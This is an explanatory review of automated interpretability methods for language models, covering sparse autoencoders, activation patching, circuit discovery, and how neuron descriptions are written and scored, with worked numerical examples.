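# Automated methods for explaining neurons and circuits in neural networks

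## Neurons, features and circuits, and what is being automated

Automated interpretability is the use of computer programs, often AI models themselves, to work out what the parts of a trained neural network do. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms produce its behaviour. This study is necessary because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Engineers write only the training procedure, which then sets the network's millions or billions of numbers.

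Early work on the internals of neural networks was mostly manual. Researchers examined single neurons and reported what they saw. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers studying the recurrent language networks of the mid-2010s found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. The automated methods that followed fall into three families. The first describes each neuron, or each learned direction, in plain language, based on the inputs that activate it. The second searches for the components behind a particular behaviour by intervening in the network while it runs. The third decomposes the network's weight matrices, mainly by singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple terms. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

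### One token's path through a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at every position. Suppose the text is "The Colosseum is in" and we look at the last position, "in". The embedding matrix turns that token into a vector, which is 1,600 numbers long in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model OpenAI released in 2019. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added, so a component in layer 3 can feed one in layer 40 directly.

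Each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers has an attention part followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. The attention part consists of heads that work in parallel, and a head moves information from one position to another. If x_j is the residual stream at position j, the head adds to position i the vector

W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where the attention weights A_ij settle which positions the head draws on and the matrices W_V and W_O settle what it copies and in what form it writes the copy down. At "in", for example, one head might fetch from "Colosseum" whatever the stream there holds about the building.

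The MLP part works on each position separately. Each of its neurons has a vector of input weights and a vector of output weights. The neuron takes the dot product of its input weights and the residual stream, adds a constant, and passes the result through a nonlinear function (the simplest, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero). The resulting number is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its output weights, scaled by the activation, to the stream. Newer models such as Llama compute the activation by multiplying two values derived from the stream, but it still scales the output weights in the same way. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer, four for every dimension of the residual stream.

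After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step converts the scores to probabilities. If the model has worked correctly, "Rome" gets one of the highest probabilities.

### Activations and weights as evidence

Researchers can study a neuron through its activations, which depend on the input text, or through its weights, which are fixed after training. These two kinds of evidence can mislead in different ways.

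Activations show what happens on real inputs, but only on the inputs someone chose to run. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a case from BERT, an early transformer, in which human annotators found very different meanings for the same direction depending on which dataset supplied the examples. Activations are also correlational, so a neuron's activity on legal text does not establish that the model uses it for anything related to law.

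Weights are the same for every input, and reading them requires no dataset. In a transformer with no layers, the product of the unembedding and embedding matrices is a complete table of which token tends to follow which. Elhage and colleagues note that the same term is present in full-sized models, where it helps with pairs like "Barack" and "Obama". In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) plotted the weights from a simpler curve detector to a curve-detecting neuron in a vision network. The strong positive weights lay along the shape of the curve, which showed how the neuron detects curves. But a weight is hard to interpret without knowing what the components it connects represent, and a large weight may connect components that are rarely active together. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the field has concentrated on activations and paid little attention to how the weights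 compute them.

### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Explaining a network neuron by neuron is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemanticity also makes the connections between neurons harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations, which nobody can examine one at a time.

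A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a direction in activation space taken to stand for one concept. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, the network stored more than two, in overlapping directions.

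An example with five features in two dimensions shows why rarity matters. The features' directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, the readout along each neighbouring direction is cos 72° ≈ 0.31, even though those features are absent. Subtracting 0.31 from every readout and setting negative results to zero removes this false signal and leaves the true feature at 0.69. This correction fails when two features, at 0 and 144 degrees, are both active with strength 1. Their vectors add up to one that points at 72 degrees, so after the correction the absent feature there reads 0.31 and the two active ones read zero. If such coincidences are rare, the network gains more from the extra features than it loses in errors.

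A neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours a neuron that fires for two features. Researchers still disagree about how far superposition accounts for real networks.

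Researchers introduced sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find the features that neurons mix together. Older techniques such as principal component analysis cannot return more directions than the activation space has dimensions, which rules them out if superposition is real. An SAE is a second, small network trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

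where the d's are a learned dictionary of directions, b is a constant vector, and the f's say how strongly each feature is present. Training penalises two things, the error in the reconstruction and the total size of the f's, and the second penalty pushes most of the f's to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons, trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features, many of which stood for one recognisable thing where the neurons had stood for several. Anything one can do with a neuron's activation, such as looking up the texts on which it is highest, one can also do with an SAE feature's.

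### Circuits, ablation and activation patching

A behaviour usually takes several features or neurons working together. The whole model can be drawn as a computational graph whose nodes are components, with an edge from one component to another that reads its output. A circuit is a subgraph that is claimed to carry out one behaviour. Olah and colleagues built their circuits from features and the weights between them. In language models, the nodes are more often whole attention heads and MLP layers, though they can be as small as single neurons or SAE features. The definition includes "claimed" because experiments are needed to test whether a subgraph carries out the behaviour. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) similarly uses "is alleged to" in its definition.

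The experiments rest on two related operations. Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation with an uninformative value, and activation patching overwrites it with the activation from a run on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains patching with two prompts that differ only in the landmark, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one during the run, and checks how the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" change. Repeating this for every layer shows where the landmark matters.

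The figures below are invented to show how to read such a result. The component is the output of one MLP layer at the last token of the landmark's name.

| Run | Logit of "Rome" | Logit of "Paris" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum prompt, untouched | 14 | 9 | +5 |
| Louvre prompt, untouched | 9 | 12 | −3 |
| Colosseum prompt, layer patched from the Louvre run | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| Colosseum prompt, layer set to its average | 10.5 | 10 | +0.5 |
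| Colosseum prompt, layer set to zero | 4 | 3.5 | +0.5 |

The unpatched runs are 8 points apart. Patching this one layer changes the difference by 6 points, so by this measure the layer accounts for about three quarters of the gap between the two prompts. A layer that changed it by 0.2 points would matter little here, even if it were important for grammar.

The last two rows have the same difference for different reasons. Mean ablation replaces the layer's output with its average over many landmark prompts. This removes the information about which landmark it is but keeps what the prompts share, such as that a place name should follow. Zero ablation removes the shared information too, so the scores for both cities collapse. Miller and colleagues note that zero is an arbitrary value and can push the model into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. The patched row is also an ablation if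 it is seen as removing "Colosseum", and is then called resample ablation. In practice, researchers repeat it with many replacement inputs and average the results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that this differs from mean ablation. If a component outputs −1 on half the inputs and +1 on the other half, and the next step turns negatives into zero, then inserting the mean gives 0, while inserting each value in turn and averaging the results gives 0.5.

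The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run ("noising") tests whether the original activation is necessary for the answer "Rome", and copying the other way ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. If a later component needs signals from two earlier components, A and B, restoring A alone has no effect, so a researcher who only denoises will miss it, whereas corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either signal is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one at a time has no effect, so noising misses both. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that real transformers contain both arrangements, including spare heads that take over when the usual ones fail.

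### The steps of hand work, and which of them a program takes over

A well-known manual study shows how these operations fit together. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, asked how GPT-2 small, the smallest model of its series, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The work has four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that bring it out, and a measure of it, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
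2. Locate the parts involved, by interventions like those above. Wang and colleagues arrived at 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.
3. Guess what each part does. They sorted the 26 heads into seven classes by function, one of which copies the right name to the output.
4. Test the guess. Their checks supported the explanation and also pointed to gaps in it.

In practice people go round the last two steps several times before they are satisfied, and published papers rarely show the failed rounds.

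This work is slow, and networks are large. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons (48 layers of 6,400), and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by present standards, has 458,752 (32 layers of 14,336). At ten minutes a neuron, one person would need about 51,000 hours, or 25 working years, for GPT-2 XL and 38 years for Llama. Ten minutes is a low estimate, as Olah and colleagues describe thousands of hours spent on individual neurons in vision networks. SAE features are more numerous than neurons, and a dictionary eight times the size of each layer would give GPT-2 XL about 2.5 million of them. For circuits, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, which have to be searched again for each new behaviour.

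The three families automate different parts of this work. Programs that write descriptions automate the guessing, and also much of the testing when a second model is used to predict activations from the description. They go through the neurons one by one, so nobody has to choose a behaviour to study first. Circuit-finding programs automate the locating by running the long series of patching experiments and returning a subgraph. Sharkey and colleagues emphasise that someone else must still work out what the subgraph's parts do. A related technique, causal scrubbing, automates the testing of an explanation that a person has already written. Decomposing weight matrices also locates parts, by proposing directions inside a matrix without running the model on any text. The output words that a direction favours give a first guess at its role.

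Automatic description began with images. Network Dissection, introduced by David Bau and colleagues in 2017, compared the image regions where a unit was active with regions that people had labelled in advance, and named the unit after the label that overlapped best. It could therefore find only concepts that people had already labelled. MILAN, from 2022, removed that restriction by generating free-form phrases and choosing the one with the strongest statistical association with the regions where the unit was active (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024). In 2023, OpenAI applied the idea to text, using GPT-4 to describe each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons.

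## Writing a description of a neuron from the text that activates it

Most automatic descriptions of neurons come from variants of the procedure that OpenAI applied to GPT-2 XL, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They called the network under study the subject and the model that writes the descriptions, in their case GPT-4, the explainer. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, set out how it works for a single neuron:

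1. Run the subject on 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long, and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Rank the excerpts by their highest single activation and keep the top five.
3. Rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and write out each excerpt as a list with one token and its activation per line. If the neuron's maximum is 6.0, a token at 6.0 gets a 10 and a token at 1.8 gets a 3.
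4. Show the lists to the explainer, along with a few solved examples, and ask for a short phrase that says what the neuron responds to.

The explainer therefore sees one excerpt in 12,000. (Atkinson and Feucht give slightly different counts, 50,000 excerpts and the top 20.) Bills and colleagues chose the top excerpts because they led to better descriptions than random ones. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random excerpt usually shows the explainer little about what activates the neuron.

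OpenAI graded each description by having another model, the simulator, predict the neuron's activations from the description alone, then correlating the predictions with the true values. Over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent of the total, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Lee and colleagues note that the 1,000 best-explained neurons were mostly in the early layers. The average score was only 0.147 in layer 10 of 48 and fell further in later layers. Scores also fell steeply as the model being explained grew, which is discouraging for a method meant for much larger models.

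Three changes raised the scores. First, GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its description and revised the description based on how the neuron responded to them. Second, the team used stronger explainer models, though scores rose slowly and GPT-4 still did worse than people. Third, the team trained the subject model with a different activation function. They also searched for directions that are easier to describe than single neurons.

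A low score can mean that the explainer missed the pattern or that no short phrase fits the neuron. Since 2023, researchers have varied nearly every step of the procedure, and their results give some idea of how much the method contributed to the low scores.

### Choosing the text

An explainer can only describe behaviour that the corpus triggers. The best evidence for this comes from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025), which presents Delphi, an open-source pipeline for describing SAE features. Paulo and colleagues ran Google's Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of web text, in pieces of 256 tokens. Of the 131,000 features in one of its SAEs, 15% never fired and 30% fired no more than 200 times. On the Pile, a corpus closer to the model's training data, those figures were 1% and 15%. The choice of corpus hardly affected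 the quality of descriptions for features that did fire. One of their measures was detection, in which a judge model uses the description to pick out the activating texts, and the median scores for the two corpora were 0.74 and 0.76.

The corpus should also resemble the text the researcher cares about. Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce studied a chat model in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), so they combined a million chatbot conversations with 10 billion tokens of web text. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends writing new descriptions from one's own dataset, because ready-made ones are based on a different distribution of text.

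A harder choice is whether to show the explainer only the strongest examples or examples from a range of activation levels. Paulo and colleagues tried both and give two example features with opposite results. In the table's fuzzing test, the judge decides whether marked tokens fit the description. Guessing would score about 0.5 on either test.

| Feature | Examples shown | Description, shortened | Fuzzing | Detection |
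|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Strongest only | A buffer that separates or protects things | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffer | Whole range | Buffers, zones or cushions, and also "buff" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Strongest only | Food and eating, often leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | Tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The first description of the buffer feature is too narrow because it fits only the strongest activations. At lower levels the feature also fires on "buff" and "Buffy", so it may have more to do with spelling than with the idea of a buffer. For the food feature, the weaker examples hid a clear pattern, and the explainer gave a description so broad that it fits almost any English sentence.

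Across more than 500 features, descriptions written from examples sampled across the whole activation range scored better on average than those written from the strongest examples. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were better at rejecting text that did not activate the feature, but their accuracy fell faster as activations weakened. The test drew its activating examples evenly from each tenth of the activation range. A test on strong activations alone would have missed this drop in accuracy, and many earlier studies used only strong activations both to write and to score their descriptions.

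Choi and colleagues used only the strongest examples, but they sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations, which their descriptions might not cover. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents sampling across the activation range as typical, while *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) still uses top examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines the two, with up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the range. That seems a sensible default, since the top examples show the main pattern and the others show where it stops holding.

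Excerpt length seems to matter less. Delphi uses 32 tokens, and changing this made little difference to its scores, although Paulo and colleagues expect short excerpts to miss features that track something over a long passage. Where the excerpt ends also matters. In GPT-style models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so later tokens can't have caused it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ends each example at the activating token. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* centres a 32-token window on the peak activation, so about half of what the explainer reads can't have caused the activation, though it may help show what the model was about to predict.

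### Examples that do not activate the neuron

An explainer that sees only activating text has no examples to rule out a description that is too broad. The standard example is a neuron Leo Gao found during the 2023 study, which fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that a description covering every use of "stop" still scored highly, and that this kind of error gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

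Random non-activating text does little to expose the error. Most SAE features fire on less than 0.1% of text, and a random sentence is unlikely to contain "stop". A useful counterexample has to be close to the pattern, such as "stop the car". Paulo and colleagues suggest finding such text through other features with similar directions, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests descriptions on up to 50 such examples per feature. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* instead searches for sentences similar to the activating ones. OpenAI's revision step had the same purpose, but GPT-4 had to invent the counterexamples.

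### The prompt and the explainer

The token-by-token lists of 2023 were long and hard to read. Lee and colleagues compared them with four simpler formats. The best format overall gave the explainer the plain excerpt followed by a list of its strongly activating tokens. This cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, it raised the average simulation score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. Five of the authors also rated the descriptions without knowing which format had produced them, and the average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the formats did not differ significantly in quality, but the shorter prompts still cost less.

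Later pipelines mostly print the excerpt as normal text with marks around the activating tokens. Delphi also lists the activation values after each example, which raised the median fuzzing score only from 0.75 to 0.76. Asking the explainer to reason step by step did not help in experiments by Paulo and colleagues and lowered scores in those by Choi and colleagues. In May 2025 Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their descriptions, changed its prompt to ask for more concise descriptions without filler such as "phrases related to", and began showing the explainer the output tokens that a feature makes more likely.

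The explainer must be reasonably capable, but beyond that point a stronger model seems to add little. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) reports that smaller models gave generic descriptions. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not much better than Llama 3.1 70B and that both did about as well as a person, although they had tuned their prompts for Llama. Researchers in 2026 still often use mid-sized or inexpensive models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, uses two open models with 32 and 24 billion parameters, each of which tests the other's descriptions. For an ordinary feature, effort is probably better spent on choosing the examples than on a more expensive explainer.

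### Describing millions of features

SAEs have so many features that the cost of describing them became a serious problem. Delphi shows its explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 examples per feature, and Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing the descriptions at $200 per million features. EleutherAI, the research group that developed Delphi, had earlier estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama or $8,500 with Claude, compared with about $200,000 using previous methods. The group has released descriptions for several SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of which has 262,000 features.

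Choi and colleagues described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each neuron needed two descriptions because neurons in this model can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations. For each description, the explainer, a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on earlier successful descriptions, wrote 25 candidates, each based on 10 to 20 of the top examples. A simulator scored every candidate on other text, and the best one went into the database. Writing the roughly 23 million candidates cost $15,951 and scoring them cost $5,174, or 4.6 cents per neuron in total. A single candidate cost only about 0.07 cents to write, so most of the difference from Delphi's costs comes from the number of candidates.

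On 100 random neurons, the selected descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert, who was one of the authors. The expert spent 3.6 minutes per neuron and could test and revise each description with the same simulator. The comparison favours the machine, because it had 25 attempts per neuron while the expert averaged three, and because the simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions. When Choi and colleagues used an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator, the machine still led, but by 0.38 to 0.34. The result supports the claim that automatic descriptions can match a careful person's on this metric, though the metric relies mostly on top-activating text. The absolute scores also depend heavily on the simulator, so the difference between 0.61 and the average of 0.15 in the 2023 study, which also had a different subject model and corpus,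 does not establish a fourfold improvement.

### One neuron from excerpts to phrase

Choi and colleagues publish the intermediate steps for neuron 8883 in layer 31, the last layer of the model. Four of its top excerpts are:

- a notice in capitals telling shareholders that they "WILL BE ABLE TO OBTAIN A FREE COPY" of a document
- a bug report with the status "CLOSED NOTABUG"
- an Italian sentence about dark matter that contains the word "stabilito" (established)
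- a Russian answer about data sets that contains the word "наборов" (of sets)

They have no topic or language in common, but each contains the letters "ab", in Latin or Cyrillic script. The prompt marks activating tokens with double braces, so the first excerpt might read "WILL BE {{AB}}LE TO OBTAIN". From excerpts like these, the explainer produced five candidates:

| Candidate, shortened | Score | What the explainer picked up |
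|---|---|---|
| Delimited terms, especially technical ones | 0.04 | The braces in the prompt |
| Capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 | The right letters, but only in capitals |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB" and "НАБ" | 0.86 | The spelling that the excerpts share |
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 | The subject matter of some excerpts |
| Stability, reliability or questions about quality | 0.08 | The meaning of words like "stable" |

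All five sound plausible, and without the scores a reader could accept any of them. The winner is also flawed, because it is a list of fragments instead of a rule, and the full version includes "aty" and "EB", which do not contain "ab". A reader cannot tell from the list whether "debt" would activate the neuron. Delphi's prompt is meant to prevent faults like these by instructing the explainer not to mention the marks or concentrate on listing example tokens.

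### Neurons that need several descriptions

A single phrase cannot adequately describe a polysemantic neuron. The explainer either describes only the most common meaning or tries to cover them all with a very general description.

PRISM deals with this by sorting the excerpts before describing them. It takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, converts each into a vector that represents its meaning, and groups the vectors into five clusters. The explainer then labels each cluster separately. OpenAI's researchers had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

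*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* tests descriptions by measuring how often a neuron responds more strongly to text written to fit the description than to ordinary text. On GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85, against 0.64 for OpenAI's single description. Some of that lead comes from taking the best of five, because the best of five descriptions belonging to other neurons still scored 0.65. The gap between 0.85 and 0.65 is better evidence that PRISM's descriptions are informative than the lead over OpenAI's. On SAE features, PRISM did no better than a method that gives one description per feature.

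*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits the draft description instead of the excerpts. GPT-4o first writes a long draft that includes every pattern it can find in the top examples. A second prompt breaks the draft into single conditions, each of the form "This neuron activates when ...". The program then groups similar conditions and keeps one from each group. Finally, GPT-4o rewrites each of these for up to five rounds, with eight new versions per round, and a simulator picks the best. On the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models tested, this rewriting raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it rose from 0.453 to 0.508, with about five descriptions per neuron. But the scores only compare NeuronScope with and without the rewriting, so they do not show that splitting the description helps.

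Splitting the draft also means that its mistakes can remain in the final descriptions. For neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, the drafts mentioned words for calculation, the start of comment lines in code, and unfinished code with "oddly placed" double braces. The double braces are almost certainly the prompt's marks around activating tokens, yet one of the six final descriptions still includes them. None of the six mentions calculation, which was the subject of the first draft.

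Another neuron in the same layer activates most strongly on texts that mention Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Cookeville, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono. The method of Choi and colleagues gives a single description, specific US cities that are often mentioned near a university. NeuronScope gives three descriptions: the token "Rolla" anywhere in a text, towns linked to notable institutions, and any populated place in the world. The first is too narrow because it covers only one of the eight towns, and the last is probably far too broad. All eight are American university towns, which none of the descriptions states outright.

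## Scoring a description against the neuron's activations

A good description of a neuron should let someone who has never seen its activations predict where it fires. Automatic scoring methods test this by giving the description to a model and checking its answers against the real activations. The model may predict a number for every token, sort texts into activating and non-activating ones, or write new text that should activate the neuron. These tasks reveal different mistakes, so a description can score well on one and badly on another.

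### Simulation

Bills and colleagues have the simulator predict an activation between 0 and 10 for every token of some excerpts that the explainer did not see. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predictions p:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)² )

where ā and p̄ are the averages and the sums run over all tokens. A perfect simulation scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations score about 0.

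Suppose the true activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 2, 0 and the simulator predicts 0, 10, 0, 2. The averages are 2.5 and 3, so the deviations are −2.5, 5.5, −0.5, −2.5 and −3, 7, −3, −1. Their products add up to 50 and their squares to 43 and 68, which gives a correlation of r = 50/√(43 × 68) ≈ 0.92. The simulator missed the weak activation on the third token and wrongly predicted one on the fourth, but these errors lower the score only slightly because it placed the peak on the correct token. If it had predicted 10, 0, 0, 2 instead, the score would have been −0.55.

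Correlation does not depend on the scale of the predictions. Dividing every prediction by 10 divides the top and bottom of the fraction by 10, and adding a constant to every prediction leaves the deviations unchanged, so predictions of 0, 1, 0, 0.2 or of 5, 15, 5, 7 would also score 0.92. This is convenient because the simulator's 0-to-10 scale differs from the neuron's, but it means the score does not measure whether the predicted activations are the right size.

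The square of the score, r², is the share of the variation in the activations that the predictions account for. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 64%, and the average score of 0.147 in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL corresponds to about 2%.

Scores vary a lot even among SAE features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) lists the first five features of one dictionary, which were not hand-picked. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, a description about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning that the activations predicted from that description had a slight negative correlation with the real ones.

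Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for each token. A cheaper method reads the simulator's probabilities for all tokens in one pass, but Paulo and colleagues note that the companies behind the best closed models do not provide these probabilities. Generating the predictions token by token with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $2.19 per feature for 100 texts.

For image models, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) uses SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, as the simulator. SigLIP needs to process each image only once, however many descriptions it scores, so testing every description on 10,000 images is practical. *LINE* (2026) still scores descriptions this way. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* also recommends using different models as explainer and simulator. If both models misinterpret a word in the same way, or if the explainer writes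 in a code that only a similar model can read, a poor description can get a high score. Bills and colleagues checked for such codes by asking people which descriptions they preferred, and people preferred those with higher scores (Atkinson and Feucht summarise the test).

### Top-and-random sampling

Most neurons are inactive on most text, so the correlation is hard to estimate from a small random sample. If a feature fires on one token in 1,000 and its firings are spread evenly through the corpus, five random excerpts of 64 tokens have a 73% chance of containing none of them. The true activations then do not vary, so the denominator of the correlation is zero and the score is undefined. If the sample contains a single firing, the score depends almost entirely on that token.

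Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, known as top-and-random sampling. A second reason for using this mixture, according to Atkinson and Feucht, is that testing on the strongest activations shows how well the method might work if polysemanticity were solved.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a typical method. It records a feature's activations on 50,000 fragments and selects the 20 with the highest activations. The explainer gets five of these, and the simulator is tested on five others plus five random fragments. Every fragment used, including the random ones, must contain some variation in activation, and the method skips any feature with fewer than 20 such fragments.

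The drawback is that the feature is unusually active on half of the test text. Bills and colleagues therefore say that a description scoring 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is a weaker claim than accounting for most of its behaviour. Paulo and colleagues accept that the sampling is biased and attribute its popularity to the expense of simulating hundreds of texts per feature. The compromise is reasonable for comparing descriptions of the same neuron, but a top-and-random score is not comparable with a score from random text alone.

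### Ablation scoring

A more demanding test puts the simulated activations back into the subject model. The experimenter overwrites the neuron's activation at each token with the simulator's prediction, lets the rest of the model run, and compares its next-token probabilities with the original ones. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

score = 1 − E[JSD(simulated, original)] / E[JSD(mean, original)]

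where E is an average over texts and "mean" refers to a run with the neuron fixed at its average activation. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions P and Q, here averaged over the tokens of a text. With M halfway between P and Q,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

In a simplified example, the model chooses between only two possible next tokens. The untouched model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.8 and "Paris" 0.2. With the simulated activation, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and with the mean activation they are 0.5 and 0.5. The divergences from the original are 0.0067 and 0.0507, so the score is 1 − 0.0067/0.0507 ≈ 0.87. A perfect simulation scores 1, one no better than the mean activation scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

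Scale matters here, so the experimenter must first convert the predictions to the neuron's scale. For the four-token example above, the best-fitting line multiplies each prediction by 0.74 and adds 0.29, which turns the predicted 10 into 7.6. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* instead chooses these two constants to maximise the ablation score itself, which gave noticeably higher scores but took more computation.

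Ablation scoring comes closest of these tests to measuring what matters, whether a description captures the activations that affect the model's output. Researchers seldom use it because it requires further runs of the subject model on top of simulation, and because Bills and colleagues found correlation to be a reasonable substitute. The results are also discouraging. On the image classifier ResNet-50, the best method in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* had an average correlation of 0.38 but an average ablation score of only 0.07, and no older method scored above about 0.02. The ablation score was roughly proportional to the square of the correlation, so half the correlation meant about a quarter of the ablation score. This is expected because predictions with correlation r account for r² of the variation. The low correlations common for neurons therefore imply even lower ablation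 scores.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that a description of an SAE feature doesn't need to predict exact activations, because most of the variation in a feature's activation comes from whether it fires at all. They treat the description as a classifier that should separate activating text from non-activating text.

The judge model receives five shuffled texts at a time and answers yes or no for each, judging the whole text in detection and the marked tokens in fuzzing. In EleutherAI's original version, all the fuzzing texts activated the feature. The program marked the activating tokens in five of every seven texts and random other tokens in the remaining two.

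The answers can be summarised in several ways:

- Precision is the share of yes answers that are right.
- Recall is the share of activating texts that get a yes.
- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of non-activating texts that get a no.

For example, suppose Gao's "don't stop" neuron is tested on 20 invented texts. Eight activate it, five containing "don't stop" and three containing "can't stop". Of the other twelve, four use "stop" differently, as in "bus stop".

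| Judge's rule | Yes, activating (of 8) | Yes, non-activating (of 12) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of "stop" | 8 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Always no | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The first description is too broad and the second is too narrow. The narrow description scores higher on plain accuracy because most of the texts are non-activating, but the broad one scores slightly higher on F1 and balanced accuracy. EleutherAI used balanced accuracy because its detection test had 50 activating texts and only 20 others, so a judge that always answered yes would have been right 71% of the time. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 texts of each kind, which makes plain and balanced accuracy equal.

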